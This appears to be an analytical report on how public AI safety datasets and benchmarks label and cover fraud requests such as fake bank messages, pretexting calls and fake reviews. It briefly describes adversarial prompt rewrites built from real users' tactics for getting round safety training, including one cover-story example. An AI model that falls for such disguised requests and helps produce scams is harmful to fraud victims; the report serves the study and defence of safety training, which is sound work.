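The table below shows where each of the three requests would probably go if the model helped with it. "Stated" means the definitions or the BeaverTails guide include that general type of act. "Inferred" means the placement depends on interpreting a broader description. All severity levels are inferred.

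| Request | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Likely severity in PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank message | Financial Crime (stated, as fraud); Non-Violent Unethical Behavior (stated, as deception); Violence, Aiding and Abetting (inferred) | Economic Crime (stated, as consumer fraud); Cybercrime (stated for online scams, inferred for a text message); Mental Manipulation (inferred) | Moderate |
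| The IT call | Non-Violent Unethical Behavior (stated, as deception); Privacy Violation (inferred) | Privacy Violation (inferred); Mental Manipulation (inferred); Cybercrime (inferred) | Minor or moderate |
| The café reviews | Non-Violent Unethical Behavior (stated, as deception); Financial Crime (inferred, if illegal) | Mental Manipulation (inferred); Economic Crime (inferred, if illegal); Cybercrime (inferred, if illegal) | Minor |

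Every placement of the IT call and the café reviews in PKU-SafeRLHF is inferred, largely because the dataset drops BeaverTails' general category for unethical behaviour. In BeaverTails, an annotator who was unsure whether fake reviews were a crime could still mark them as deception. The nearest equivalent in PKU-SafeRLHF is Mental Manipulation. An annotator who thought that term too strong for the reviews, and who didn't consider them illegal, might find no category that applied and mark the pair as safe. Training on that label would then treat the fake reviews as harmless.

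One of the paper's examples mentions pretexting by name. The user asks how to break into a government database, and the answer recommends several methods, including "pretexting or masquerading". Its labels are Cybercrime and Endangering National Security, and its severity is rated severe. These labels reflect the break-in and its target but don't show that the answer involves deceiving anyone, so a person looking for pretexting would have to search for the word or read the answers.

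### Prompts written to order

The two datasets also differ in who wrote the prompts. Ji and colleagues thought BeaverTails, which used existing questions, might have many examples of some harms and very few of others. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they had language models write 77.6% of the prompts, one category at a time. A model they call Alpaca3-70B wrote 63.6% of the total, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote 14%. At least some of the rest came from BeaverTails, whose prompts mostly originated with Anthropic's crowdworkers.

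The process had three steps:

1. The researchers drafted safety guidelines for each category and wrote many example prompts, of which they kept 30 per category, covering all three severity levels.
2. They gave a model the guidelines, the severity rules and some of the examples. The model then had to write three new harmful questions, in increasing order of severity, that broke at least some of the guidelines.
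3. To make the prompts longer and more varied, they had Alpaca3-70B guess why a user might ask each question and add that background in the user's voice. A question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater, for instance, gained a sentence about how much the factory pays for treatment.

This should increase the amount of fraud in the dataset, because the models had to write questions for Economic Crime, Cybercrime and each of the other categories separately. Fraud prompts no longer depend on a crowdworker happening to think of the subject. The models wrote about 34,600 prompts in total. An equal split would give each category about 1,800, or about 7,300 across the four that can include fraud, but the paper does not give the actual division.

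The examples help less with a particular kind of fraud. If none of the 30 examples for Economic Crime mentions a fake review, the model would have to generate the idea without an example.

The severity levels leave even less room for everyday deception. Only one question in each set of three was supposed to be minor, and the café reviews hardly fit any other level. If the prompts were divided equally, Economic Crime would have about 600 minor prompts to cover all petty offences. The other two questions in each set push the model towards investment schemes and attacks on the financial system rather than everyday deception.

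The effect on variety is harder to judge. Ji and colleagues took equal numbers of prompts from both datasets and mapped them by similarity. The PKU-SafeRLHF prompts covered a wider area. The average length also rose, from 18.5 to 28.1 tokens (words or parts of words). This is reasonable evidence that the collection as a whole is more varied, but it doesn't show that the fraud prompts are. The 19 separately generated subjects could cover a wide area even if the prompts within each were near copies, and the added background can make a prompt longer without changing the fraud that the user wants help with.

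The questions may be repetitive because Ji and colleagues generated them at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. If one word is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 2^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. They generated the questions at 0.2, which makes the favoured word 32 times as likely, and the answers at 1.5, which makes it only about 1.6 times as likely. The answers therefore had much more room to vary. Changing the examples from one batch to the next would make the questions somewhat more varied.

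The prompts probably vary less in form than in subject. The researchers asked the models for harmful questions, and their examples of added background all end in a question, usually beginning "How do I" or "How should I". But the bank message, IT call and café review prompts are all requests to write something, so the weakness that Bianchi and colleagues found in training on questions probably applies here too.

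The models did not always follow their instructions, which may have accidentally helped. For example, Alpaca3-70B wrote a prompt about how to increase a business's online presence and attract more customers. Both answers give ordinary marketing advice and are marked safe. A café owner might ask the same question, and training on such examples could help a model learn that wanting more customers is not in itself suspicious.

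### How large are the fraud categories?

Ji and colleagues chart each category's share of the unsafe pairs in BeaverTails, with a separate chart for categories below 6%. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a pair may have several labels. In their discussion, they describe the violence category as one of the more common and Child Abuse and Animal Abuse as under-represented, but they don't discuss the size of Financial Crime or Non-Violent Unethical Behavior. They tested finished models on a balanced set of 140 prompts, ten per category. The ten for financial and property crime had to represent every such crime, from pyramid schemes to car theft.

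Generating prompts by category did not balance the categories in PKU-SafeRLHF either, and Ji and colleagues still list a more balanced distribution among their plans for future work. They too present the category shares as a chart, but readers can work out the size of some categories from the correlations they report.

Two labels have the most negative correlation possible, for their sizes, when no pair has both. In that case p₁₂ is zero and the formula for φ reduces to

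φ = −√(o₁o₂)

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds of each label, that is, p/(1 − p). Rare labels therefore cannot have a strongly negative correlation. If two labels each applied to 5% of the pairs, φ could not go below about −0.05.

The correlation between Economic Crime and Mental Manipulation is −0.275. This is possible only if at least one of the two labels has odds of 0.275 or more, meaning it applies to at least 21.6% of the pairs. The correlation between Mental Manipulation and Cybercrime is −0.296, so at least one of those labels must apply to at least 22.8%. Therefore either Mental Manipulation applies to more than a fifth of the pairs, or Economic Crime and Cybercrime both do. If every pair had one label and the 19 categories were equally common, each would apply to about 5%. These minimums assume that the paper used the usual correlation coefficient. The paper doesn't specify which pairs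 it included, though they were probably the unsafe ones.

So at least one of the categories that can include fraud is large. It may not contain much everyday fraud, though, especially if it is Mental Manipulation. The records with that label include requests to manipulate someone emotionally, to make a person feel bad about themselves without noticing, and to fabricate evidence to sway public opinion. The last request is probably the closest to a fake review, but it concerns politics or public debate, and annotators rated one of its two answers severe and the other moderate.

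## How do later public datasets cover the same requests?

Two large public collections from 2024, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, deliberately include fraud. Both contain prompts that a language model wrote for each harm on a list, but both lists put fraud under a label that also covers other illegal activities. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 (2025) has a separate label for fraud and deception, though few examples have that label, and the safety data in a fourth project has no fraud label. None of the four has a label that names pretexting or fake reviews.

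### One label for fraud and other crimes

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak use nearly the same list of 13 harms, in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Fraud is in the malicious uses group, under "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities". *WildTeaming at Scale*, the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, gives only one example of this label, a request for ways to smuggle narcotics across borders.

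Scams could have had their own label, since one typology of harmful online content, listed in the Allen Institute for AI's catalogue, separates them from other kinds of exploitation.

WildGuardMix, unusually, publishes a count for every label. These are the counts of training rows for the labels where everyday deception could plausibly fall, with the largest named label for comparison. A direct prompt asks openly for something harmful, while an adversarial prompt disguises the request to get around a model's safety training.

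| Label in WildGuardMix | Direct | Adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities | 1,164 | 1,116 | 2,280 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,149 | 450 | 1,599 |
| Encouraging Unethical/Unsafe Actions | 1,658 | 762 | 2,420 |
| False or Misleading Information | 2,647 | 1,437 | 4,084 |
| Private Information (Individual) | 1,008 | 1,527 | 2,535 |
| Social Stereotypes & Discrimination | 3,178 | 3,165 | 6,343 |

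The fraud label covers about 5% of the roughly 43,100 harmful rows in that count. Many prompts appear twice, so there are fewer different prompts than rows. *WildGuard* describes 6,062 direct harmful prompts paired with both a refusal and a compliant answer, and another 10,451 with no answer. That makes 22,575 rows (2 × 6,062 + 10,451), which matches the total for direct harmful prompts. If fraud prompts repeat at the average rate, the label's 1,164 direct rows contain about 850 different prompts.

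Many of those prompts may have nothing to do with deceiving anyone. In a small public sample of prompts with WildGuardMix's labels, six are labelled as fraud: three about drugs, two about hacking and one about smuggling protected animals. The requests most like the IT call have other labels. A plan to trick a company's employees with phishing emails and phone calls is labelled as a cyberattack, a phishing campaign against an organisation's database as sensitive information, and a question about forging email headers as private information. The sample is too small for an estimate, but it shows that 2,280 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the amount of fraud in the dataset.

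The café reviews would probably fall under false information or unethical actions. *WildTeaming at Scale* illustrates the unethical label with a fake social media profile in the name of the user's ex. This is impersonation, but it is meant to ridicule rather than to gain anything.

### Prompts written from a list of topics

The WildGuardMix researchers described each label and then listed narrow topics within it by hand. The topics they published as examples are for the stereotypes label and include body shaming and discrimination over immigrant status. They gave GPT-4 a label, its definition and one topic, and told it to write three specific, realistic requests that a model should refuse. A program then removed requests that shared too much wording with others.

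As with PKU-SafeRLHF, whether fraud is included no longer depends on a crowdworker thinking of it, but GPT-4 would reliably produce requests for fake reviews only if someone had put that topic on the list.

For WildJailbreak, the researchers gave GPT-4 five hand-collected examples per category instead of a topic list. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives no count for fraud, but the dataset's total of 50,050 direct harmful prompts is exactly divisible by 13, the number of categories. If each category had an equal quota, the fraud label would have 3,850 direct prompts, more than three times its row count in WildGuardMix. The paper does not confirm a quota, and the exact division could be a coincidence.

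The form of the prompts also suits everyday deception better than the short questions in BeaverTails. The direct harmful prompts often contain phrases such as "a blog post" (514 times) and "please generate a" (466 times), so a fair number ask for a finished piece of writing, as the bank message does. Requests for instructions are still common, as "on how to" appears 3,279 times.

WildJailbreak also has 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts. A language model made them by rewriting the direct prompts with two to seven tactics taken from real users' attempts to get around safety training. There are about 1.65 rewrites for each direct prompt, or some 6,400 under the fraud label if the quota is real. The rewrites vary the wording but add no new frauds, and they are paired with the same refusals as the original prompts.

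Some of the rewrites also involve a pretext. In one, the user claims to be working on a memory research project and asks for details of a named person's therapy sessions. This user is trying to deceive the model, while the user in the IT call wants the model's help deceiving a person. Training on the therapy prompt may help a model recognize a cover story without making it less likely to write one for a user.

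Both datasets include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which should reduce over-refusal. WildJailbreak has 50,050 direct prompts of this kind, including a question about what identity theft means and one about how to check that an artwork is authentic, to avoid accidentally dealing in stolen goods. A bank's request for a sample scam message is harder to distinguish from a harmful request, because a scammer could request the same text.

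### Filters that may remove mild fraud

WildJailbreak's researchers trained a classifier to discard generated prompts that posed no risk. Its labels matched human labels for 90% of direct prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. This step risked discarding borderline prompts such as the one for café reviews, because a request for ten cheerful paragraphs about coffee contains no word that marks it as harmful.

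A similar problem affects the prompts from real users. WildGuardMix has 944 prompts from public chatbot logs that OpenAI's moderation tool identified as harmful. The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue lists the tool's five main categories as sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. A politely worded request for a bank scam fits none of these, so the prompts closest to everyday use probably contain the least fraud.

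### Fraud as a leftover category in Aegis 2.0

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 34,248 examples for training guard models. Annotators chose from 12 core categories of harm, none of them called fraud. If none fitted, they could select "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine extra categories, including Fraud/Deception.

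That label therefore contains mainly the deception that annotators could not place elsewhere. Most ordinary scams already fit the core category Criminal Planning/Confessions, which expressly covers financial crimes. The instructions also told annotators to use as few categories as possible, so an annotator who filed the bank message under Criminal Planning would have had no reason to add the fraud label. Ghosh and colleagues call the nine extra categories sparse and show their sizes only in charts, but even an exact count of examples with the fraud label would understate how much fraud the dataset contains.

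The other two requests are harder to categorize. The IT call might count as Criminal Planning, as a privacy violation or as Manipulation, another of the extra categories. The café reviews could fall under Fraud/Deception or Immoral/Unethical, or be labeled "Needs Caution", which is for ambiguous cases. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated examples. The researchers treated it as safe in all the reported experiments, so a guard model trained this way would learn to let such requests through.

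A scam can be classified as financial advice. Ghosh and colleagues wrote definitions for several new categories, including one for financial advice, to test how well their guard model handled them. One sample violation in the financial advice category offers a guaranteed 20% monthly return from an unregistered hedge fund, a typical pitch for an investment scam.

The researchers also compared the topics in Aegis 2.0 with those in WildGuardMix, using software that groups similar texts. Phishing was well represented in both. Banking and financial information were among the five topics that were common in WildGuardMix but rare in Aegis 2.0, so Aegis 2.0 probably has fewer examples similar to the bank message.

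Listing fraud as a separate category made little difference to the guard model's overall score. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version with only the core categories in its instructions and another that also had the nine extra categories, including fraud. The examples and their safe or unsafe labels were the same. The longer list raised the average score on outside tests from 0.787 to 0.803. When they added 5,200 examples of refusals to the training data, the version with the shorter list did slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.808. These scores cover all harms together, so they don't show whether the model got better at detecting fraud.

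### A safety set with no fraud label

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about a request before refusing it. Their training data had 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones from Anthropic's red-team data. They picked the 200 by hand to cover the common kinds of malicious request, which they divided into seven groups: violent crimes, hate and discrimination, privacy violations, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and guns and illegal weapons.

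Fraud could still appear in groups named for other subjects. A question about stealing someone's identity would fit the privacy group, and fake reviews might just fit fake news. The bank message has no obvious place, since it is neither news nor a violent crime. With 200 prompts in seven groups, the average group has fewer than 30, and any prompts about fraud would be mixed with those on the group's main subject.

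Si and colleagues were studying over-refusal, not building a general safety dataset, but they fine-tuned 15 models on this data, the largest with 70 billion parameters. How those models respond to a scam request depends on their pretraining and on what they learned from refusing other harms.

### Four sets with different aims

CoCoNot, TRIDENT, STAR-1 and FalseReject-Train each have a more specialised purpose. Li and colleagues, who introduce their own 2,400-example set, compare the four datasets' sizes and methods but do not break the data down by harm.

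CoCoNot has about 11,000 examples in one part and 900 in another. Only some concern safety, so its size is a poor guide to how many harmful requests it contains, let alone fraudulent ones.

TRIDENT comes in two versions, with about 26,000 and 19,000 examples. To vary the requests, a model wrote them from the viewpoints of different invented personas. This could help with fraud, since a struggling café owner and a bored teenager would ask for different deceptions. The dataset includes at least some fraud. In one prompt that Li and colleagues reproduce from the smaller version, the user asks whether their "fraudulent corporate activities" will escape justice and which legal loopholes might help. But this is white-collar crime, and the user is asking for advice rather than a deceptive text.

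STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, meant for training models that reason before they answer. Its makers kept the examples that GPT-4o scored highest. If the set had as many categories as WildGuardMix and the same number of examples in each, about 77 would cover fraud and all other illegal activities combined.

FalseReject-Train addresses the problem of models refusing harmless requests. Its 15,000 prompts look harmful but aren't, and the answers teach a model to help. The prompts cover 44 categories, with an average of about 340 in each. The dataset could teach a model to help a bank write an example scam for training, but it contains no refusals of real scams, so a developer would have to combine it with other data.

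### How old prompts spread

Many of these datasets share prompts, and many of the shared prompts come from Anthropic's data. For Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data. Si and colleagues took their 200 questions from the same data, and BeaverTails also uses opening questions from it. Aegis 2.0 draws on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and three other collections.

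WildGuardMix shows how the same material can arrive by several routes. It includes 9,491 prompts that people wrote for earlier datasets, and all of them come from Anthropic:

- 6,000 are harmless prompts from the "helpful" part of the Helpful and Harmless data.
- 3,099 are prompts that also make up the training data of the first Aegis.
- 243 are red-team prompts that also appear in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs.
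- 149 come from the "harmless" part of the Helpful and Harmless data.

Each new selection can lose rare subjects. If four of Anthropic's 38,961 red-team conversations asked for fake reviews, a random draw of 2,000 would miss all four about 81% of the time, and a draw of 200 would miss them about 98% of the time. Si and colleagues chose their 200 to fit seven groups that don't include fraud, which probably makes a miss more likely. A later dataset that borrows its requests from the smaller one cannot recover the lost requests by adding new answers or labels.

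Rewriting doesn't restore them either. When Bianchi and colleagues turned questions into instructions, they changed the form of the prompts but not their subjects.

Gaps in Anthropic's data affect a later dataset more when a larger share of it is reused. WildGuardMix reuses 9,491 prompts, of which 2,130 are harmful, or about 5% of all its harmful rows. GPT-4 wrote most of the rest from a separate list, so those gaps matter little there. In Si and colleagues' dataset, every harmful prompt is reused.

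Borrowed prompts can also influence a dataset without appearing in it. The classifier that filtered WildJailbreak was trained partly on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. If those sources have few examples of mild fraud marked as harmful, the classifier would be more likely to discard new examples of mild fraud.

Reuse also makes coverage look better than it is. If four datasets each contain the same 50 scam prompts, a developer who combines them gets 200 rows but only 50 different scams. Reuse can also weaken tests, because HELM Safety uses Anthropic's prompts to evaluate models that may have trained on them. However, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) found little similarity in wording between the training and test prompts of Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and a third dataset, in any combination.

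### Datasets built around fraud

A dataset about scams does not necessarily train a chat model to refuse requests for help with them. For example, real messages labeled "scam" or "genuine" would train a filter that protects the recipient.

Scam AI offers seven open datasets for detecting fraud that uses AI. One contains 847 deepfakes made with eight face-swapping tools, and another contains 3,066 examples for detecting forged documents. The company's work on forgeries covers receipts, financial forms and identity checks. These datasets help to develop and test detectors for images and documents, but they contain nothing for training a chat model to answer requests for the bank message, the IT call or the café reviews.

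### Which models use the newer sets

Olmo 3 is the best-documented chat model trained on these datasets. Its training data includes examples from CoCoNot and others derived from WildGuardMix. The WildJailbreak researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 200,000 examples from the dataset mixed with 300,000 general ones.

Aegis 2.0 is mainly used to train guard models. Ghosh and colleagues used it to build one from Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* (2026), an open safety classifier, lists the dataset among its references. Islam and Surdeanu used Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix to train much smaller guard models that also highlight the words that make a prompt unsafe. This approach may work poorly on the request for café reviews, since no single word in it is unsafe.

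Their results also suggest that the two datasets are not interchangeable. After training on Aegis 2.0, their largest model scored 87.5 out of 100 on Aegis 2.0's test prompts but 79.0 on WildGuardMix's. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 87.7 on WildGuardMix's and 81.6 on Aegis 2.0's. Differences in subjects, wording or ideas of harm could each explain the drop, and the scores do not separate fraud from other harms.

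The table below compares the main training sets. The sizes and sources of the last four come from Li and colleagues' comparison, which does not list the harm labels.

| Dataset | Size | Where fraud sits | Source of prompts | Label naming fake reviews or pretexting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (training part) | 86,759 items | Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities: 2,280 rows | Mostly GPT-4; some from Anthropic's data and real chats | No |
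| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 pairs | Fraud/Assisting illegal activities: no count given | GPT-4, with rewrites by GPT-4 and Mixtral | No |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 examples | Fraud/Deception (sparse); Criminal Planning/Confessions | Anthropic's data and three other collections | No |
| *Think Before Refusal* safety data | 200 prompts | No fraud label; possibly privacy or fake news | Anthropic's red-team data | No |
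| CoCoNot | About 11,000 + 900 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| TRIDENT | About 26,000 and 19,000 | Not listed; includes at least one corporate fraud prompt | A model writing as invented personas | Not listed |
| STAR-1 | About 1,000 | Not listed | Selected by GPT-4o scores | Not listed |
| FalseReject-Train | About 15,000 | Not listed; 44 categories of harmless prompts | Not listed | Not listed |

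## Is fraud under-represented, and which kinds of it are missing?

Fraud as a whole is not rare in public safety data, and it is one of the most common subjects in the prompts that researchers use to test models. But coverage varies by type of fraud. Phishing and investment scams appear repeatedly, while fake reviews and pretexting by phone seldom have their own category.

### What ten earlier test sets contain

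*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of refusals, gives the best reason to doubt that fraud is under-represented. It first sorted 3,656 prompts from ten older test sets into 44 topics. Fraud was among the most common, along with hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes. Fraud had roughly three times as many prompts as self-harm (the paper gives the ratio as both "over 3x" and "nearly 3x").

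The researchers made their list of topics in two stages. First, they pooled the categories of older datasets and split the broad ones, so that "Illegal Activities" became fraud, animal-related crimes and several others. Then they used GPT-4 to assign every prompt to one topic or to "Others". Four of the researchers read the prompts in "Others" and decided whether to add or divide topics, and they repeated this until all four were satisfied.

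The survey's main limit is that all ten collections were evaluation benchmarks, so a model could face hundreds of fraud prompts in testing after seeing almost none in training. Test sets and training sets can share very few prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares one safety training corpus with several test sets, including AdvBench, which Xie and colleagues also surveyed. Only 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts appeared in the corpus.

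Test sets also contain fraud because their makers planned for it. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts in 11 categories, one of which is fraud and deception. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts in ten categories, including fraud and tax fraud. Scams and fraud is one of the five areas in SimpleSafetyTests. If each set divides its prompts evenly, fraud makes up about 9% of HEx-PHI and 20% of the other two. Anthropic's crowdworkers followed no such plan. In WildGuardMix, the fraud label covers only about 5% of harmful rows.

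The three-to-one ratio also depends on how broadly the researchers defined each topic. Their fraud topic, "Fraud, Scams, and Deception", covers everything from phishing emails to letters about fake lottery prizes, while self-harm is a narrower subject. If there were 150 prompts about fraud and 50 about self-harm, splitting fraud into five equal topics would leave 30 prompts in each, and each would look under-represented next to self-harm.

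Mild deception may be missing from the count. Xie and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to choose "Others" whenever a request was neutral or unclear, and a request for ten café reviews could easily look neutral. They print the instructions in full but give no accuracy figure for GPT-4's sorting.

### Number and variety

A count of fraud prompts says little about how many different frauds a model will see. One way to measure variety is the effective number of types:

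N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each type's share of the prompts, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum is over all types. N is the number of equally common types that would give the same variety.

A hypothetical dataset of 1,000 fraud prompts might contain 900 requests for phishing emails and 100 prompts split evenly among nine other kinds of fraud, or about 11 each. The phishing prompts contribute −0.9 × ln 0.9, or about 0.095, to the sum. The other nine kinds together contribute −0.1 × ln 0.0111, or about 0.450. The total is 0.545, and exp(0.545) is about 1.7. By this measure, the dataset is less varied than one with two equally common kinds of fraud, even though it covers ten.

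A second invented dataset has 200 prompts, 20 for each of the same ten kinds of fraud, so its effective number is exactly 10. It is a fifth of the size of the first dataset but has nearly twice as many examples of each of the nine kinds that were rarer there.

The effective number, N, counts only the types on the chosen list, so a collection can score close to the maximum while leaving out a whole kind of deception. For example, *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) introduces FinRedTeamBench, which has 989 prompts over 34 kinds of financial misuse. Each kind has between 28 and 31 prompts, so N is just under the maximum of 34. The list includes insurance fraud, investment fraud and account takeover, but it has no entry for fake reviews or for pretexting by phone. N also ignores variety within a type, so twenty bank messages that differ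 only in the name of the bank would count the same as twenty unrelated ones.

For most training sets, N cannot be calculated from published figures, because it requires a count for each kind of fraud and the public counts are only for labels such as "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities".

### Which kinds of fraud appear

Phishing is the easiest kind of fraud to find. Ghosh and colleagues found it well represented in both WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, and Xie and colleagues use a phishing email as their example for the fraud topic.

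Phishing doesn't always count as fraud. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 314 narrow risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. It places spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation) under security, in a group about confidentiality. Any difference between the amount of fraud in this test set and the amount in SORRY-Bench will therefore partly reflect how each defines fraud.

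Zeng and colleagues also checked how many of their 45 broader risk classes three older test sets covered. SALAD-Bench, which includes Anthropic's red-team prompts, covered 32, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. None covered "Unfair Market Practices". Fake reviews might belong in that class, since they take trade from honest rivals, but they could equally go under fraud, misrepresentation or misinformation. The missing class is therefore only a hint that commercial deception gets little attention.

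*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a newer version of the same test, divides fraud more finely than most tests do. It keeps fraud, schemes, misrepresentation and unfair market practices as separate classes, and generates the same number of prompts for each narrow risk within them. Its software also uses new legislation to generate proposals for further risks, 21 so far. These mostly concern subjects such as stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks and election manipulation, so new laws have added little to the test's coverage of everyday fraud.

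SORRY-Bench has a topic called "false advertising", but defines it as advertising harmful or unhealthy products, such as tobacco and payday loans. The sample prompt is a request for loan advertisements aimed at poor families with medical emergencies. Nobody in it pretends to be a customer, so this topic wouldn't show whether a model will write the fake café reviews.

Impersonation is common in collections built around scams. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) reports 18,648 simulated conversations between a model playing the scammer and another playing the target, spread almost evenly across ten types of scam, including investment and romance scams. In at least six of the ten, the scammer pretends to have a job or relationship, such as being a loan officer, a police officer or an acquaintance. The IT call uses the same method, but none of the types has a caller posing as a colleague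 to collect details about staff. Fake reviews are also absent, perhaps because they involve no conversation with a victim.

*Fraud-R1* (2025) is another large collection, with 8,564 cases from phishing scams, fake job postings, social media and news. Like the simulated conversations, it tests whether a model resists a fraud, not whether it refuses to write one. A developer could reuse the material to train refusals, but would first have to turn each scam message into a request to write it and pair that request with a refusal.

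| Kind of fraud | Class of its own? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Yes, in AIR-Bench 2024 (spear phishing) | WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, SORRY-Bench, Fraud-R1 |
| Investment scams | Yes, in FinRedTeamBench (30 prompts) and the simulated scams (1,865 conversations) | Also a sample prompt in Aegis 2.0, as financial advice |
| Impersonation for gain | Yes, in the simulated scams | Two types alone, acquaintances and officials, have 3,729 conversations |
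| False advertising | Yes, in SORRY-Bench | Ten prompts, on a definition about harmful products |
| Pretexting by phone | None in the sets above | A WildGuardMix prompt about tricking staff with emails and calls; a passing mention in PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Fake reviews | None named in the sets above | Possibly within broader classes, with no count |

The last two rows don't prove that the prompts are absent, because a class called "Fraud" could contain fifty requests for fake reviews and the published figures would not show it.

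### Repeated prompts

The simplest form of repetition is an exact copy, and Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, removed exact copies of prompt-answer pairs from three of the datasets covered earlier:

| Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (smaller release) | 30,207 | 30,120 | 0.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 164,236 | 159,478 | 2.9% |
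| Aegis 2.0 (pairs with a usable label) | 15,930 | 14,247 | 10.6% |

These figures are low for the two Peking University sets, but they are a minimum, because different answers to the same question count as distinct pairs, as do questions that differ by one word. The figures also cover all subjects together, so the rate for fraud could be higher or lower.

Near-copies are harder to define. Xie and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two prompts share by the total number of different words in the pair. "Write ten reviews of a café" and "Write ten reviews of a hotel" share five of seven different words, which gives 0.71. The measure detects templates like these but would miss a completely reworded bank message. They compared each of their 440 prompts with its closest match in the older sets, and about 17% scored above 0.8, even though they had set out to write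 many new prompts.

Some of the older test sets contain far more repetition. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench were nearly identical to another prompt in the set, and that "commit identity theft" was among the most frequent three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Since Xie and colleagues appear to have counted topics before removing duplicates, part of fraud's large share may come from a few fraud ideas worded in many ways.

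Prompts generated by language models have a similar problem. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that synthetic safety datasets often repeat the same structures, with safe examples phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands. It trained a simple classifier that uses only which words a prompt contains, then discarded the examples the classifier could label with confidence. This cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The remaining examples should include a larger share of prompts like the café request, which is harmful but contains no harmful word.

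Test sets can also contain copies of training prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* found 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts in the training corpus, 185 of them word for word.

### What recent reviews have measured

Reviews of safety datasets seldom distinguish kinds of fraud. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts from five open collections by similarity of meaning. The five included BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, which developers use for both training and testing. None of the six clusters they settled on is labelled fraud, though there are labels such as self-harm, weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

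This result is compatible with the SORRY-Bench survey, even though self-harm gets a cluster here and fraud doesn't. A language model named each cluster from only four prompts, using the categories of Aegis 2.0, which puts financial crime under Criminal Planning. A cluster full of scams would therefore probably have been named Criminal Planning.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a larger review of 210 benchmarks, found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover. Nobody has a better count of fraud because counting it in those benchmarks would mean reading their prompts. An earlier review, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), found that developers and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of the open datasets available for evaluation. Even a test set that covered fake reviews very well would therefore change little unless developers adopted it.

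Coverage of fraud is probably worse outside English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits 25 language slices and finds that data for less-resourced languages is thinner and less thoroughly checked. Two of the collections it examines most closely, AfriHate and AfriSenti, cover hate speech and sentiment. A developer relying on such collections would have very few examples of fraud to train on.

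### How the mix compares with reported fraud

Official complaints give some idea of which frauds people actually meet. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be a trusted person or organisation. These made up nearly one in three of all its fraud reports (FTC, 2026). Some of the costliest begin with a fake security alert, often one that claims to be from a bank, and bank impersonators caused the highest reported losses of any business impersonators. Fake bank messages are thus a major part of real consumer fraud. They are less prominent in at least one training dataset, Aegis 2.0, where Ghosh and colleagues found banking topics rare compared with WildGuardMix.

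The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), sorts its complaints differently. The table combines its 2025 counts with its list of the ten costliest crime types that year. Victims of the tenth type lost $282 million, so losses from any unlisted type can't have been higher than that.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | At most $282 million |
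| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3 billion |
| Advance fee | 7,762 | At most $282 million |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | 5,623 | At most $282 million |

Phishing draws the most complaints, and it also seems to be the most common kind of fraud in safety datasets. Tech support scams draw tens of thousands of complaints a year, yet none of the training sets covered earlier has a separate class for their pretext. These scammers commonly pose as IT support, as the caller does in the IT call, although that caller targets an employee and wants information.

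The FBI and the FTC cover and classify fraud differently, so their data do not give a single real-world mix of fraud types. The FBI collects reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC looks at consumer scams more broadly, and their data overlap, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FTC could class a text message about an unpaid road toll as a government imposter scam, while the FBI could class it as phishing.

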